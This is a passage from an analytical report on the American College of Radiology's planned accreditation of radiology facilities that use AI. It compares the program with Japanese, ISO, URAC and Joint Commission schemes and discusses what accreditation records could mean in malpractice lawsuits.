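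ACR's interests also partly coincide with patients'. If poorly managed AI injured people, radiologists would face lawsuits and lose trust, so ACR has reasons to want high standards. Other possible overseers have conflicts of interest too. For example, Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026) reports that 12 US health systems and Aidoc formed the Diagnostic AI Consortium in August 2026 to share evidence and governance lessons. Aidoc sells many of the products that such hospitals would need to judge. The group may produce useful evidence, but it would be a poor choice to decide whether an Aidoc customer passes accreditation.

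ACR is probably the best organization to run the first version of this program, but it should not be the only one to check the results. It could publish how many applicants fail and why, let outside researchers study the data, and add patients and independent statisticians to the committee that makes decisions. Even a few outsiders would be a change, since only physicians wrote the parameter.

### Whether the program is the first in the world

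ACR's claim to have launched the world's first accreditation program for radiology facilities using AI is true only if "accreditation" is defined fairly narrowly. The Japan Radiological Society was already certifying facilities for managing imaging AI by July 2023, when articles on how the certification works appeared in the magazine Watanabe wrote for.

Before that, the society had certified facilities for MRI safety, and it listed 512 of them as of September 2021 (Japan Radiological Society, 2021). It certified only the items that matched what each hospital had reported, so the process seems to have depended at least partly on paperwork. It is unclear whether anyone visits hospitals to check how they manage AI, and Watanabe does not say that hospitals need the certificate to collect the insurance fee.

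The Japan Radiological Society's management guideline for diagnostic-imaging AI (2025) requires each hospital to have a board-certified radiologist in charge. The radiologist keeps a register of each product's name, maker, users and start date, and makes sure that users know the warnings and test results in its official instructions. The radiologist must also take a course from the society every year, train the hospital's users regularly and record who attended. The society's board first approved the guideline in December 2021 and revised it in April 2025.

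About once a year, the hospital should also look for problems, for instance by surveying its staff. It reports any problems to the manufacturer and reports its use of AI to the society. Under the guideline, hospitals should not raise patients' expectations beyond what the software can do, and should explain to them that the physician makes the final decision and may disagree with the software.

The Japanese guideline and ACR's parameter both cover governance, inventory and training. The largest difference is that the Japanese guideline does not ask hospitals to test a product on their own cases before using it. A hospital could therefore follow every item and still not know that a product missed a third of the bleeds in its scans. ACR's program should be much more demanding if its reviewers examine local tests and monitoring data.

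The Japan Radiological Society also certifies AI software separately from facilities. Its list of certified software had 43 entries from January 2023 to February 2026, including programs from Fujifilm, Canon and Siemens. A hospital can use certified software badly, so certifying software does not replace certifying facilities.

Other organizations had begun to assess AI in healthcare more generally before ACR's announcement.

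| Scheme | What it assesses | Began |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Radiological Society certification | How radiology facilities manage diagnostic AI | By July 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How any organization manages AI | December 2023 |
| ARCH-AI | Radiology facilities, by their own attestation | June 2024 |
| URAC accreditation | Healthcare organizations that use or develop AI | September 2025 |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Guidance for healthcare organizations, with voluntary certification planned | September 2025 |
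| ACR AI Accreditation | How radiology facilities select, use, monitor and govern AI | Pilot in early 2027 |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. Outside auditors can certify a hospital, a bank or a software company against it, so it contains nothing about reading scans. URAC, a nonprofit healthcare accreditor, has separate tracks for organizations that use AI and those that develop it. A radiology practice might be able to apply, but URAC's reviewers would probably look more at policies and risk management than at whether the practice chose a sensible mix of head CTs to test an AI tool.

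The Joint Commission could have more influence than any of them. It published its guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, risk and bias, training, and voluntary reporting of safety events. Hospitals already depend on the Joint Commission because Medicare accepts its accreditation in place of a routine state inspection. It also added new requirements for imaging safety in general to its hospital program on January 1, 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Joint Commission imaging requirements start soon*. If it made AI governance a condition of hospital accreditation, most hospitals would have to respond, whereas they can ignore ACR's program.

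A hospital might then face two or three reviews of the same AI committee. The organizations could avoid some duplication by accepting one another's findings. For instance, the Joint Commission could check the hospital-wide policies and let ACR judge the imaging products. No such agreement appears to exist yet.

ACR's program may well be the first in which radiologists review another facility's evidence on its imaging AI and decide whether it passes. That would be a real advance over attestation. But the program has not yet accredited a facility, and claims to be first can depend heavily on wording, as with ACR's May 2026 description of ARCH-AI as the "first international" facility quality program.

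### Liability

A patient who sues for malpractice usually has to show that the physician or hospital failed to meet the standard of care, roughly what a reasonable professional would have done in the same situation, and that the failure caused harm. Expert witnesses normally explain that standard to the jury and may cite published guidelines.

In the parameter's preamble, ACR calls the document an educational tool, denies that it sets a legal standard of care and cautions against using it in lawsuits over clinical decisions. ACR says a physician may reasonably depart from the guidance because of the patient's condition, limited resources or newer knowledge. But it also suggests that a physician who departs substantially consider recording the reason, which would be useful mostly if somebody later questioned the decision.

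Courts can take a different view, as two cases in a footnote to the preamble show. In 2013 the Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat an ACR standard on fluoroscopy, a type of live X-ray imaging, as a national rule on who may perform it, relying on ACR's statement that its standards are educational. In *Stanley v. McCarver*, a 2003 Arizona appeals case, a radiologist saw an abnormality on a job applicant's chest X-ray, but the applicant did not learn of it and later turned out to have lung cancer. A concurring opinion described guidelines from medical specialty organizations as useful for deciding what a physician owed a patient, even though ACR's standards alone do not settle the question.

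Neither case involved AI, and a concurring opinion does not bind other courts. Still, the two cases suggest that a disclaimer will help a radiologist but will not keep the parameter from being used in court.

Accreditation could give the recommendations more force because a facility agrees to meet a published standard and writes its own policies to do so. Suppose the hospital that uses HeadFlag writes a policy to test every new version before radiologists see its results. The vendor installs version 3.3, nobody tests it, and it misses a bleed that version 3.2 would have caught. The patient's lawyer could cite the policy as evidence that the hospital knew to test the update. The hospital might reply that the radiologist read the scan promptly anyway, so the missing test made no difference.

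If most similar facilities became accredited, an expert could also argue that local testing had become normal practice everywhere. That argument would be weak in 2027, with 10 pilot sites, but stronger if thousands of facilities joined. An unaccredited practice could then find it harder to defend having done no testing.

Accreditation may also help the defense. A hospital that tested its detector, trained its staff and investigated warnings has evidence that it acted reasonably even though the software failed. The certificate alone would be weaker evidence, particularly if the reviewers never examined the product involved.

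Records of how often a product is wrong may be especially valuable. In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to judge a fictional lawsuit over a missed brain bleed. When the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had not, 72.9% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI's alerts were false made them much more sympathetic to the radiologist. Real jurors hear days of testimony, so the percentages may not apply to them. But a radiologist sued after overriding a HeadFlag alert would clearly want the jury to know that about half of the product's alerts are false, and could prove it only if the hospital had kept records.

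Facilities also have to consider whether their records could be used in lawsuits. Many states protect some peer-review discussions from this, but the protection varies and may not cover an AI committee's minutes or a monthly report. A hospital should ask its lawyer how to organize these records before it applies.
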